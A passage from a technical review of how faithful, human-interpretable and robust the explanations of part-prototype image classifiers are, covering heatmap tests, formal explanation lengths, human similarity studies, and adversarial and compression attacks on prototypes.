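| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer version | 0.1% | 20.3% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

A fall of 23.7% can matter in a close decision. In the earlier example with two sparrows, it would lower the clay-coloured sparrow's head score from 4.61 to 3.52. If the other scores stayed the same, the probability of "clay-coloured sparrow" would drop from about 90% to 75%, even though no pixels in the highlighted head had changed.

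InfoDisent, which adds prototypes to a frozen backbone, has the most stable explanations in the table and the largest loss of accuracy. Its top prototype kept its score and its location in the image while prototypes of other species rose above it. ProtoQuant's answers hardly changed, but its boxes still moved by about a fifth, which its developers attribute to inaccurate methods of drawing them. Some of ProtoQuant's stability may also come from passing similarities through a steep softmax, which can keep a score near its maximum while the underlying match weakens.

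These are worst-case results, because Sacha and colleagues chose the changes that would do the most damage. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much those pixels contribute in an ordinary photograph.

Sacha and colleagues propose a fix that changes how the network is trained. The network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted region masked out, and a penalty discourages differences between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. With both measures, the fall in ProtoPNet's score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%. Its accuracy stayed at about 76% on unaltered photographs and rose from 68.2% to 74.0% on altered ones.

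Using both measures adds about 40% to training time, nearly all of it for the second pass. The random rectangles alone add very little time and reduced the fall to 5.0%, so a developer with a limited budget might start with them. Neither measure helped ProtoPool much, and its score still fell by 8.4% with both.

The benchmark requires access to the network's gradients but no retraining. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores could try a cruder version, covering everything outside the box in grey and checking whether the prototype's score falls. A large fall would suggest that the box left out something important, though the grey itself might also have lowered the score.

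### Limiting what each cell can see

Carmichael and colleagues try to remove the cause of the problem with a network called PixPNet. It takes its vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller, and calculates exactly which pixels can affect each cell. Its heatmap gives those pixels the cell's score, using the highest score where receptive fields overlap. The region for a match therefore includes every pixel that could have influenced the match.

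In the restoration test, this mapping recovered the score with fewer pixels than the enlarged grid on every backbone tested. On one with an average receptive field of 15.7%, the mapping needed 7.0% of the pixels and the enlarged grid needed 35.5%.

Smaller receptive fields generally meant lower accuracy. On uncropped bird photographs, PixPNet reached 75.3% when the average field was 9.7% of the image, 79.8% at 52.5%, and 81.8% at 100%. These versions use different backbones, so field size does not explain the whole difference. The most accurate version does not limit the field, so users can't rule out any part of the image from its heatmaps. Even a field of 9.7% is as large as a square almost a third as wide as the photograph. It could cover a bird's whole head, so the user would not know whether the beak or the eye mattered.

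The repair requires a new network, and it does not suit the frozen vision transformers used in much of the recent work, where every position can draw on the whole image. Calculating the receptive fields is still useful without the repair, and it requires only knowledge of the network's architecture. If the fields cover the whole image, the edge of a box does not show where the model's evidence stops.

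### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Blacked-out pixels and adversarial changes both produce unnatural images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using computer-generated birds of 50 invented species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can render the same bird without its beak, and they include birds with missing parts in the training images so that such a picture resembles what the network was trained on.

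The single-deletion test removes one part at a time and records how far the model's score for the correct species falls. It then compares the resulting order of importance with the order implied by the explanation. The result is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they are reversed.

ProtoPNet originally scored 0.24, worse than chance. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code, and after they corrected it the score was 0.75. It rose to 0.83 when they took importance from the similarity maps instead of the boxes. The order of importance is therefore mostly right, at least on simple images, and the box discards some of the network's information. Showing the map instead requires no retraining.

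The maps did worse than the boxes on three tests of whether an explanation includes all the parts that matter. For example, when only the parts marked as important remained in the image, the prediction stayed the same 91% of the time with boxes and 84% with maps. Opłatek and colleagues argue that boxes do well on these tests because they mark too many parts, since a box that covers most of the bird rarely misses an important part.

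Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched in test images. Of these, 26.3% touched no part of the bird and 18.5% covered four or five of its five parts. Yet removing background objects one at a time almost never lowered the score for the correct species by 5% or more. If the network hardly used those objects, many of the patches that missed the bird were probably in the wrong place. This agrees with Xu-Darme and colleagues' findings for ProtoTree on real photographs.

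Rectangular patches are also a problem outside bird photographs. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce prototypes from a model that estimates neighbourhood house prices. Each patch is so large that a viewer can't tell which of the things in it affected the estimate. Their survey still lists rectangular patches and misplaced matches as open problems.

### How many scores it takes to guarantee an answer

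Even if every heatmap were accurate, the few matches shown on screen could leave out the reason for the model's answer. Nauta and Seifert's view that part-prototype networks are complete by design holds only for the full set of scores and weights.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It gives two photographs these scores:

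| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photo A | Score, photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In photo A, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "royal penguin". In photo B, they are 137 and 115, so it answers "emperor penguin". The best match in both photos is a royal beak with a score of 8. If the screen shows only the best match, the user sees the same explanation for both answers.

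An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the model will make the same prediction for any image that shares them. The simplest way to build one is to list prototypes from the highest score down. Any unlisted prototype must then score between zero and the lowest listed score. After each addition, the program tests the predicted class against each rival, giving the unlisted prototypes whichever possible scores would most help that rival. It stops when the predicted class wins every test.

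For photo A, the royal beak score alone doesn't guarantee the answer, because the emperor prototypes could also score up to 8. The next highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, limits all the others to 3. In the worst case, emperor then totals 81 and royal 95, so these two scores guarantee the answer, although the second is evidence for emperor, the losing class.

Real networks need far longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image collections, and the average list had more than ten scores in six of them. It had about 239 on CUB and about 25 on a collection of car photographs. These averages leave little doubt that three to five pictures are usually too few for a guarantee. They don't by themselves support the paper's stronger conclusion that nearly all standard ProtoPNet explanations are misleading for these models, since correctly classified cars needed only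 about 12 scores on average.

A guarantee also has to cover the worst case, which may combine scores that no real photograph would produce. If so, a shorter list would be enough in practice. Soria and colleagues tried to rule out some impossible combinations with geometry. For example, if a cell is at distance 1 from a wing prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a beak prototype, the cell must be between 4 and 6 from the beak prototype. With this method, explanations of correct predictions on CUB needed an average of 671 pairs of cells and prototypes, and explanations of incorrect ones needed all 98,000.

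*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other designs. With the simple list on CUB, ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 scores, ProtoPool 67, TesNet 58 and PIP-Net 18. PIP-Net needs so few because its scores can't exceed 1 and its weights are never negative and mostly zero, so the unlisted prototypes have little power to change the answer. However, its lists vary widely from one photograph to the next, and on a set of flower photographs even its shortest type of explanation needed 103 scores.

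A user can compute the simple list without changing the trained network. For ProtoPNet on CUB, this took about one second per photograph. One of the two geometric methods took about 41 minutes on average, and for TesNet neither geometric method finished within the time limit.

Hardly anyone will read a list of 314 matches, but Soria and colleagues suggest using a list's length as a sign of uncertainty. In the 2025 experiments, wrong predictions needed longer lists than right ones, with 352 scores against 217 on CUB and 141 against 12 on cars. However, close decisions tend to need longer lists, so the length may add little to what a user could learn from the gap between the top two totals.

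Simplifying the last layer can shorten explanations. In PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues replace the learned weights with a plain sum of each species' own ten similarity scores. By their count, this cuts the explanation of one species' total from 4,000 numbers in ProtoPNet to ten, and it removes a training stage. The ten scores fully explain that total, but they don't show why it was higher than the runner-up's.

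## Checking that people see the similarity the model reports

Even an accurate outline does not show why the network scored two patches as alike. If the network matched them on a texture that people don't notice, or only because every other prototype was a worse match, the person will see no resemblance, or one that the network did not use.

### Why a match need not look like one

Training rewards a part-prototype network for telling classes apart. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) that the network is right whenever an image is closer to a prototype of the correct class than to any prototype of another class, even if the image is far from all of them. Suppose a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a squared distance of 3 to the only clay-coloured sparrow prototype and 5 to the only Brewer's sparrow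 prototype. ProtoPNet's formula turns these distances into scores of about 0.29 and 0.18. Both matches are poor, but the network still gives the right answer.

ProtoPNet's cluster cost does not ensure that patches the model scores as similar look similar to people. It measures closeness in latent space, and the backbone that maps patches into that space changes during the same training, so two patches can move closer together there without looking any more alike.

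While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues found an extreme case in which the matched regions looked very little like the prototypes. They had trained TesNet on seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives, and it classified about 88% of the images correctly. Each group had only one prototype, so the same patch of a fox had to match every photograph of a fox.

Simple artificial images make the cause easier to see. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) rendered scenes of three classes, each with two shapes that appeared in no other class. A person would expect one prototype per shape. ProtoPNet learned two similar prototypes for each class, because one shape was enough to identify the class and training did not reward learning the other. In a harder version, where classes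 shared shapes, a single prototype sometimes covered part of a cube and part of a cone.

There is also a mathematical reason, which Jia and colleagues describe for their network, AMP. Leaving aside its learned weights, AMP multiplies a cell's vector by each of a species' prototype directions, squares the results and adds them up. For the vector (3, 4), two directions along the axes contribute 9 and 16, a total of 25. If both directions turn by 45 degrees, they contribute 24.5 and 0.5, and the total is still 25. The answer is the same, but the first explanation shows two matching parts and the second shows essentially one. Training only for correct classification therefore does not favour the directions that a person would recognise. AMP's learned weights limit how freely the directions can turn, and extra penalties push each one towards a small area that the others do not cover. Even so,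 these areas can look unlike the patches that represent them.

*DisParQ* shows that a network can drift far from human categories without losing accuracy. Its experiments used PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts. For each labelled part tested, they used a network's prototypes to find the most similar region in the other photographs, then checked whether it was the same kind of part. ProtoQuant found the same part 79.2% of the time before it learned any class labels and 62.6% afterwards. When training also changed the backbone, the figure fell to 35.2%, although classification accuracy was practically the same (88.1% against 87.8%). Learning class labels had little effect in some other cases. PIP-Net with a frozen backbone lost only about one point on the same test, and neither network changed much on birds.

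### The first ratings by people

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues measured the gap by asking online workers to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. They hid the similarity scores and shuffled the order of ProtoPNet's prototypes so that the ratings would reflect only the pictures.

For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation. According to the *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, people rated similarity from 1 for "not similar" to 4 for "similar". Higher numbers mean greater similarity for both the people and the network, so a reversed scale does not explain the low correlation.

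The ProtoPNet result is harder to interpret. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings. The rank correlation was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12). The negative sign probably indicates agreement between people and the network. Kim and colleagues infer a gap between human and model judgments from the lack of a significant negative correlation, which makes sense only if rank 1 was the network's closest match. If so, a negative correlation means that people gave higher ratings to the matches the network scored as closer.

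The p-values are also consistent with a correlation computed over only ten points, presumably the ten rank positions. With ten points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The ProtoPNet result therefore doesn't rule out moderate agreement with people, and the ProtoTree figure is stronger evidence of a gap.

The participants used the pictures as the design intends. On average, they rated the ProtoPNet prototypes 2.9 for species they judged correct and about 2.0 for species they rejected. Kim and colleagues conclude that people understood how the model reaches its decisions. The participants at least understood the rule, which is to pick the species whose prototypes look most like the photograph. But the rule works only if images that look similar to a person also score as similar in the network.

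### A larger test with seven methods

Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of *HIVE*. It covered only two part-prototype networks and one dataset. Its four-point ratings may be unreliable, because people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar". It showed participants ProtoPNet's rectangles, which are too broad. It also used species labels to judge the quality of prototypes, though nothing suggested that the participants knew 200 species of bird. Finally, it grouped prototypes by class and hid their scores, whereas the network compares all the prototypes at once and uses their scores.

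Whether the last objection applies depends on the purpose of the test. Kim and colleagues hid the scores, which is necessary when testing whether people see the similarity the network reports. Researchers would have to show the scores if they wanted to know whether people can follow the network's whole calculation.

Davoodi and colleagues trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and the seven animal groups for their own study. These included Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to one another, and SPARROW, which adds penalties meant to give each prototype one narrow meaning. The baseline was ACE, which groups similar image patches but does not classify anything. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the area where the heatmap was above 70%. Online workers had to answer all seven practice tasks correctly to take part, and two of every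 ten tasks in the study checked their attention.

There were three experiments:

- In the first, workers saw prototypes from two methods. They had to imagine someone pointing to the outlined region and saying that the image shows a bird, for example, because of this part. They could accept one prototype, both or neither.
- In the second, workers saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it had matched in a new image. They chose the pair whose regions were conceptually similar, or answered "both" or "none".
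- In the third, workers saw a new image with its ten highest-scoring prototypes, the regions they matched, their relative scores and their class labels, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

| Method | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people judged similar | Network's answers people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
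| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | – |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

In the study by Davoodi and colleagues, people found most prototypes meaningful on their own but judged fewer than half of the matches similar, whichever method produced them. The study tested only the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, so weak matches from the bottom of a long list can't explain this result. It also didn't use *HIVE*'s rating scale or rectangles, so those can't explain it either.

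People accepted fewer prototypes from SPARROW than from any other method, even though it was designed to produce coherent ones. Evidently, a penalty in latent space does not have to produce anything people can see.

The exact percentages mean less than the overall pattern. The study reports no figure for randomly paired patches, so it is unclear how far 43% is above the rate at which people would accept a random pair. The workers may have been strict, since they accepted only 31% of ACE's pairs, which the tool had grouped as examples of one concept. The other pair on the screen may also have influenced them. They accepted 31% of TesNet's matches when these appeared beside SPARROW's, but 53% when they appeared beside ProtoTree's.

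Some of the apparent gap may also come from misplaced outlines. Davoodi and colleagues drew tighter outlines, but still based them on the networks' activation maps, which can point to the wrong place. A worker who sees a beak matched to a branch can't tell whether the network compared the two or the outline is in the wrong place. Researchers would have to repeat the second experiment with a method such as PRP to separate these causes.

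### Predicting the answer without seeing the similarity

The last column of the table shows that people correctly guessed the model's answer in 85% to 96% of cases for four of the five networks tested. Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people could understand how these networks reach their decisions, but participants didn't need the pictures to guess the model's answer.

Suppose the screen shows ten prototypes. Six belong to class 17, with relative scores between 100% and 91%. Three belong to class 42 and one to class 8, all with lower scores. Participants have been told that the AI chooses a class according to how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. They can therefore answer "17" from the labels and scores alone, whether or not they see any resemblance in the pictures.

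ProtoPool's result fits this account. Its classes share prototypes, so Davoodi and colleagues showed the three main classes for each prototype. Participants then had up to 30 labels to weigh instead of ten, which made counting them harder. Their success rate fell to 49%, even though ProtoPool's pictures were not much worse than Deformable ProtoPNet's in the first two experiments.

The choice of images also made the task easier. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the network gave the same answer when it used just its ten highest-scoring prototypes. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their answers under this restriction. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its answers on birds, and only 39% when it used 100 of its 202 prototypes. The guessing results therefore apply only to images that ten prototypes can explain.

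This seems to conflict with the counts by Soria and colleagues, in which ProtoPool needed far fewer scores than ProtoPNet to guarantee an answer. But the guarantee allows the remaining prototypes any score they could possibly have, while the top-ten test removes them. In the worst case, ProtoPool's lower-ranked prototypes are less able than ProtoPNet's to change the answer, but on ordinary photographs ProtoPool depends on many of them together.

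An easy way to test whether the pictures help people predict a model's answers would be to replace them with random patches, keep the labels and scores, and see whether people's predictions get worse. An overseer who hears that users can predict a model's answers from its explanations should ask whether anyone has run this test.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

In a smaller study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 15 people looked at sets of unlabeled prototypes and had to say which of ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, the prototypes came from. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's, compared with 10% for random guessing.

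The same people then judged prototypes one at a time, knowing the class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful for identifying the class. The two results are compatible, because one clear picture of a snowmobile is enough to identify the class even if the other nine show snow. ProtoTree did worse partly because many classes share the prototypes near the top of the tree. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that the path to "snowmobile" looks like a path to "aeroplane" until the last prototype, which shows snow.

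The game tests whether people recognise what a set of prototypes represents, but not whether they see the prototypes in a new image. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues looked at the matches and found that a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and a whole vehicle. A prototype showing the neck of a rusty blackbird matched eyes, beaks and necks.

Drawing the heatmaps more precisely with PRP didn't always make the similarity obvious. In the original picture, one prototype seemed to show the back of a red-breasted merganser's head, but PRP highlighted beaks, so one of the two pictures was misleading.

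### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

By 2023 there was little sign of progress. Davoodi and colleagues had people choose the more similar of two matches, and they chose TesNet's 72% of the time and ProtoPNet's 64%. They chose matches from the four other part-prototype networks, all newer than ProtoPNet, between 44% and 52% of the time.

The 120-person study in *DisParQ* has more encouraging results. Participants could choose one of four regions or answer "none of the above", and the table shows how often they picked the region that the model had matched to a prototype. CFM, another recent method, takes its concepts from a model trained on images and text.

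| Method | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 52% | 50% | 57% | 49% |

Random guessing would be right at most 25% of the time, so people could follow all three methods to some extent. DisParQ was clearly better than PIP-Net on PartImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, and somewhat better on cars. The two were practically equal on birds. Even with DisParQ, people missed the model's region about three times in ten.

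With 120 participants, the averages for these questions are fairly precise. But each method's result depends on only 21 matching questions, seven in each of the survey's three versions, so a different sample of prototypes might change the comparison.

The 69% for DisParQ can't be compared with the 43% for TesNet, because the tasks differ. Davoodi and colleagues asked participants whether two regions were similar. In the *DisParQ* study, a participant could find the right region by ruling out the other three, even if it looked only vaguely like the prototype.

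*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that this shortcut can matter in a related task. In the standard version, people see images that strongly activate a network's feature and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The study replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% with one network and 54% with another, because they could still work out what the feature was *not* about. Correcting for this advantage reversed the ranking of the two networks. The *DisParQ* questions differ in form and include "none of the above", but a similar control would show how much of the 69% comes from elimination.

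Other recent work leaves the question open. Jia and colleagues report that AMP improves accuracy and causal faithfulness, but neither shows whether people see the similarities it uses. Better backbones may not help either. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, which several of the 2026 prototype methods build on. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a network's internal vectors into features that each respond, ideally, to one thing. Participants studied a feature through nine example images with heatmaps and one synthetic image, then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the medians were:

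| Model | How well people located its features |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80 |
| CLIP | 80 |
| DINOv3 | 80 |
| SigLIP | 71 |
| DINOv2 | 71 |

All four newer general-purpose models did worse than the ordinary classifier of the same size, and more accurate models were no easier to follow. These results are for features, so the ranking may not apply to prototypes. DisParQ, for example, uses DINOv2 and did well with people. But a developer can't assume that a more capable backbone will produce matches that people recognise.

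A developer also can't confirm that people see the similarity by asking them whether they understand. In a second task, participants described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they had located those least accurately and their descriptions agreed least with one another.

### Whether automatic measures can replace people

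Tests on people cost money and have to be repeated for every new model, so researchers often use a formula instead. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) proposes three kinds of measure for a model that explains its answers with whole images. The first uses two formulas, LPIPS and DISTS, to estimate how similar two images look to a person. The second, subclass alignment, checks whether a model trained only on broad classes retrieves examples that share the new image's finer class. The third estimates how much information about the image the model's prototypes preserve.

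Averaged over five datasets, their network improved on the earlier ProtoPFormer by 17% in visual similarity and had about twice its subclass alignment. Subclass alignment is useful because a model that learns only what separates the broad classes need not score well on it. In medicine, it could show whether a model trained only with the labels "benign" and "malignant" still retrieves lesions of the same type as the one being examined. Visual similarity is less specific, since two photographs can look alike because of their backgrounds. Neither measure establishes what a person will notice.

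The *DisParQ* experiments evaluated the same methods with formulas and with people, so the two kinds of result can be compared directly. On birds, the formula was purity, which uses the labelled body parts to measure how consistently a prototype lands on one part. DisParQ scored 54.5%, while PIP-Net scored 37.3% or 47.0%, depending on the stage of training. People also judged DisParQ's bird prototypes to be more consistent, but they were hardly any better at finding them in a new image. On PartImageNet, people rated the consistency of all three methods similarly low but found DisParQ's regions much more often. No single score would have predicted both how consistent people judged the prototypes to be and how often they could find them.

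Measures that rely on labelled parts also depend on how annotators divided each object. PartImageNet treats an animal's head as one part, so a model that separates the snout, eyes and ears scores lower, though a person might find the smaller parts easier to recognise.

*HIVE* gives a further warning, but about heatmaps rather than prototypes. Its supplement uses three formulas to check whether heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method for ordinary classifiers, fall on the object. On birds, the hottest point lay on the bird for 92% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones. On the images that participants saw, the formulas' scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the answer.

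Some evidence, however, suggests that computed measures can predict human results. Colin and colleagues cite work by Zimmermann and colleagues, who replaced human judgments of individual network units with a formula for perceptual similarity and found that it correlated with the human results. In their own study, Colin and colleagues found that locality, or how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in one area, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's performance across the six models. A developer could use such measures to discard poor designs early, then test the remaining ones on people.

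That final test need not take long. Participants in the *DisParQ* study answered 42 questions in a median time of under nine minutes. A good version would hide class labels and scores, draw the regions with a heatmap method that has passed a deletion test, and include some uninformative prototypes to measure how often people can answer correctly by elimination. The participants should be the people who will supervise the model, since a radiologist may see a resemblance that an online worker misses.

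### Bringing the two kinds of similarity closer

If the gap arises because training rewards only classification, the obvious remedy is to add another training objective. PIP-Net adds one that aligns altered versions of the same image patch, which teaches the network to ignore some differences that people ignore. The alignment does not stop the network from grouping patches that people see as different, and it does not help with kinds of variation that the developers did not think to include. In the *DisParQ* study, people could follow PIP-Net well above chance, and on birds about as well as DisParQ, so the alignment may have helped, but the study did not test PIP-Net without it.

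Kim and Ha instead train their network to reconstruct the image from the same internal vectors that select its prototypes, so the vectors must retain more than what separates the classes. The network loses some accuracy as a result. When they loosened a penalty that keeps each explanation to a few prototypes, or gave the network longer vectors, it became more accurate but its explanations got moderately worse.

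The most direct remedy is to train the network on people's similarity judgments. Developers can show people three images, ask which of the last two looks more like the first, and penalise the network whenever it places the other one closer to the first. Liu and colleagues (2023) train representations on such judgments in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*.

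Colin and colleagues also recommend human judgments as a training signal, but their results suggest that the kind of judgment matters. They compared each model with people's coarse similarity judgments about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and with fine judgments within a category, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. The more closely a model matched people's coarse judgments, the more easily people could locate its features, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. Matching the fine judgments made no detectable difference.

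With only six models and several kinds of alignment to test, one of these correlations could easily be a coincidence, and only the first was statistically significant. None of the models was trained on the judgments for this study, so the results do not show that such training would work. If the pattern is real, it limits how much the remedy can help with fine-grained tasks. Coarse judgments may help a person recognise that a prototype stands for a wing, but to choose between two sparrows, the person needs to see how their wings differ.

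Closing the gap would help an auditor, but it could also remove a warning sign for someone judging a single answer. A strange-looking match might make the person hesitate when the network confuses two similar species, although today's networks also produce strange matches for many correct answers.

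## Testing prototypes against noise, compression and deliberate manipulation

A prototype that matches a bird's head in one photograph may match its belly in another that looks identical. A deployed model receives images from different cameras and at different compression settings, and people may deliberately manipulate some of them. An overseer therefore needs to know whether an explanation stays the same when an image changes in ways a person would not notice.

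### A head prototype that matches a belly

Whole-image prototypes were the first to fail this kind of test. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) examined an early network that compares a handwritten digit with 15 stored prototypes. One image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After they altered its pixels, it was closest to a prototype of a 0, at 0.94, while the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.12 and 1.29. The network still answered "2", even though its explanation now showed a 0 as the closest match, because its last layer weighs all 15 distances, not just the smallest.

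Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, were the first to show that slight changes to an image can move a ProtoPNet prototype's match to the wrong place. They took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype matched in a sensible place, such as the head, then searched for pixel changes that would lower the score there and raise it elsewhere. No pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. In one example, the head prototype's match moved to the bird's belly and scored even higher than it had on the head, while the network still named the right species.

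To test how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to change where the network located each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This was a lenient test, since moving one prototype out of five was enough and any new location counted. The search also requires full access to the network, so accidental noise is unlikely to have the same effect. Still, the result shows that a network can classify a photograph correctly without matching its prototypes in the right places.

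### Compression as an invisible shortcut

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues put a flaw into the training data. They randomly picked 100 of the 200 CUB species, compressed all photographs of those species as JPEGs at 20% quality, and left the other images unchanged. A real dataset could have the same flaw if photographs of different classes came from different sources. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice.

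The three networks identified 80% to 82% of the test photographs that followed the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% of the original test photographs. The two test sets differ in only half of the species, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The networks had learned to use compression as a shortcut, since it indicated which half of the species to consider. The shortcut raised their scores on test photographs with the same flaw, where they were 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNets with the same backbones trained without the flaw.

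The explanations did not reveal that compression had helped the prototypes to match, because a picture of a wing cannot show this. For a compressed photograph, they showed patches of birds beside similar patches, with high scores. Without the compression, the same prototype's score dropped sharply and different prototypes often scored highest, although the photograph looked the same.

This shortcut is harder to audit than the text on mammograms described earlier, because an auditor can see the text. Every prototype here comes from a real photograph of the right species, so an auditor who looks through all 2,000 may find nothing wrong. A better test is to re-save the test images at several quality levels and check whether the answers and the top prototypes change. An auditor can run this test even if they can only submit images and read the output.

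### How stable the matches are under ordinary noise

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a score for stability under random noise, a milder test than deliberately chosen noise. The score uses the labelled body parts in CUB. They draw a 72 by 72 pixel box around a prototype's best match and list the parts inside it, then add random noise to the photograph and repeat the process. The score is the share of cases in which the two lists are identical, averaged over all prototypes.

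The consistency score, a companion measure computed without noise, is the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species. The table gives the range across five backbones.

| Network | Stability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 19.8–28.9% | 10.0–21.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8–60.4% | 15.1–31.6% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 53.5–64.7% | 39.9–61.4% |
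| ProtoPool | 55.3–62.7% | 32.4–48.5% |
| TesNet | 58.2–67.5% | 46.8–63.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 63.5–72.1% | 56.5–72.0% |

Noise changed ProtoPNet's list of parts in at least 40% of cases on most backbones. Huang and colleagues reduced these changes by making the deep layers keep more of the image's layout and by letting each prototype count only towards its own species. Their network was also more accurate than ProtoPNet.

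The score is better for comparing networks than for measuring an absolute failure rate. It counts a shift of a few pixels as a failure if the eye ends up just outside the box, yet it passes a prototype that matches empty background both times, because both lists are empty. The box also comes from the enlarged grid, which can mark the wrong place. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the score to FunnyBirds, which has more precise part labels.

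Everyday damage to images affects the answers too. ProtoViT identifies about 85% of clean bird photographs. In *ProtoTTA*, Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) tested it on copies with 13 kinds of damage, and its average accuracy fell to 51.9%. It identified about 41% of photographs with added noise or blur, and 67.7% of those with JPEG compression.

Other neural networks also lose accuracy on damaged images, so these figures do not show that prototypes make a model more fragile, but they do count against the hope that prototypes make it more robust. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) found that, judged by accuracy alone, prototype networks for reading ballots are as vulnerable to deliberate attacks as ordinary classifiers.

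### Birds explained by cars

The tests so far changed only the images, but Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the network's prototypes. They took ProtoViT networks that classify the CUB birds and replaced the stored bird patches with patches from photographs of cars. For comparison, they also tried patches from bird species not in CUB. The table shows accuracy on birds after they adjusted the networks to the new prototypes.

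| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny (the smallest) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the first backbone, cars worked as well as unfamiliar birds. Ma and colleagues originally reported 85.8% accuracy for ProtoViT with this backbone, so a buyer who compared the manipulated network's accuracy with the published figure would notice nothing wrong. But the explanations had become absurd. In one, the network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight (a score of 3.23 out of 4).

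A network can recognise birds using car patches as prototypes because it computes with the prototypes' vectors, not their pictures. Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches whose vectors were close to those of the bird patches they replaced, so the numbers the network used changed little. When they used car patches without matching the vectors, accuracy was only 69% to 77%. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the vectors and weights separate the species, but not evidence of what a prototype means to a person.

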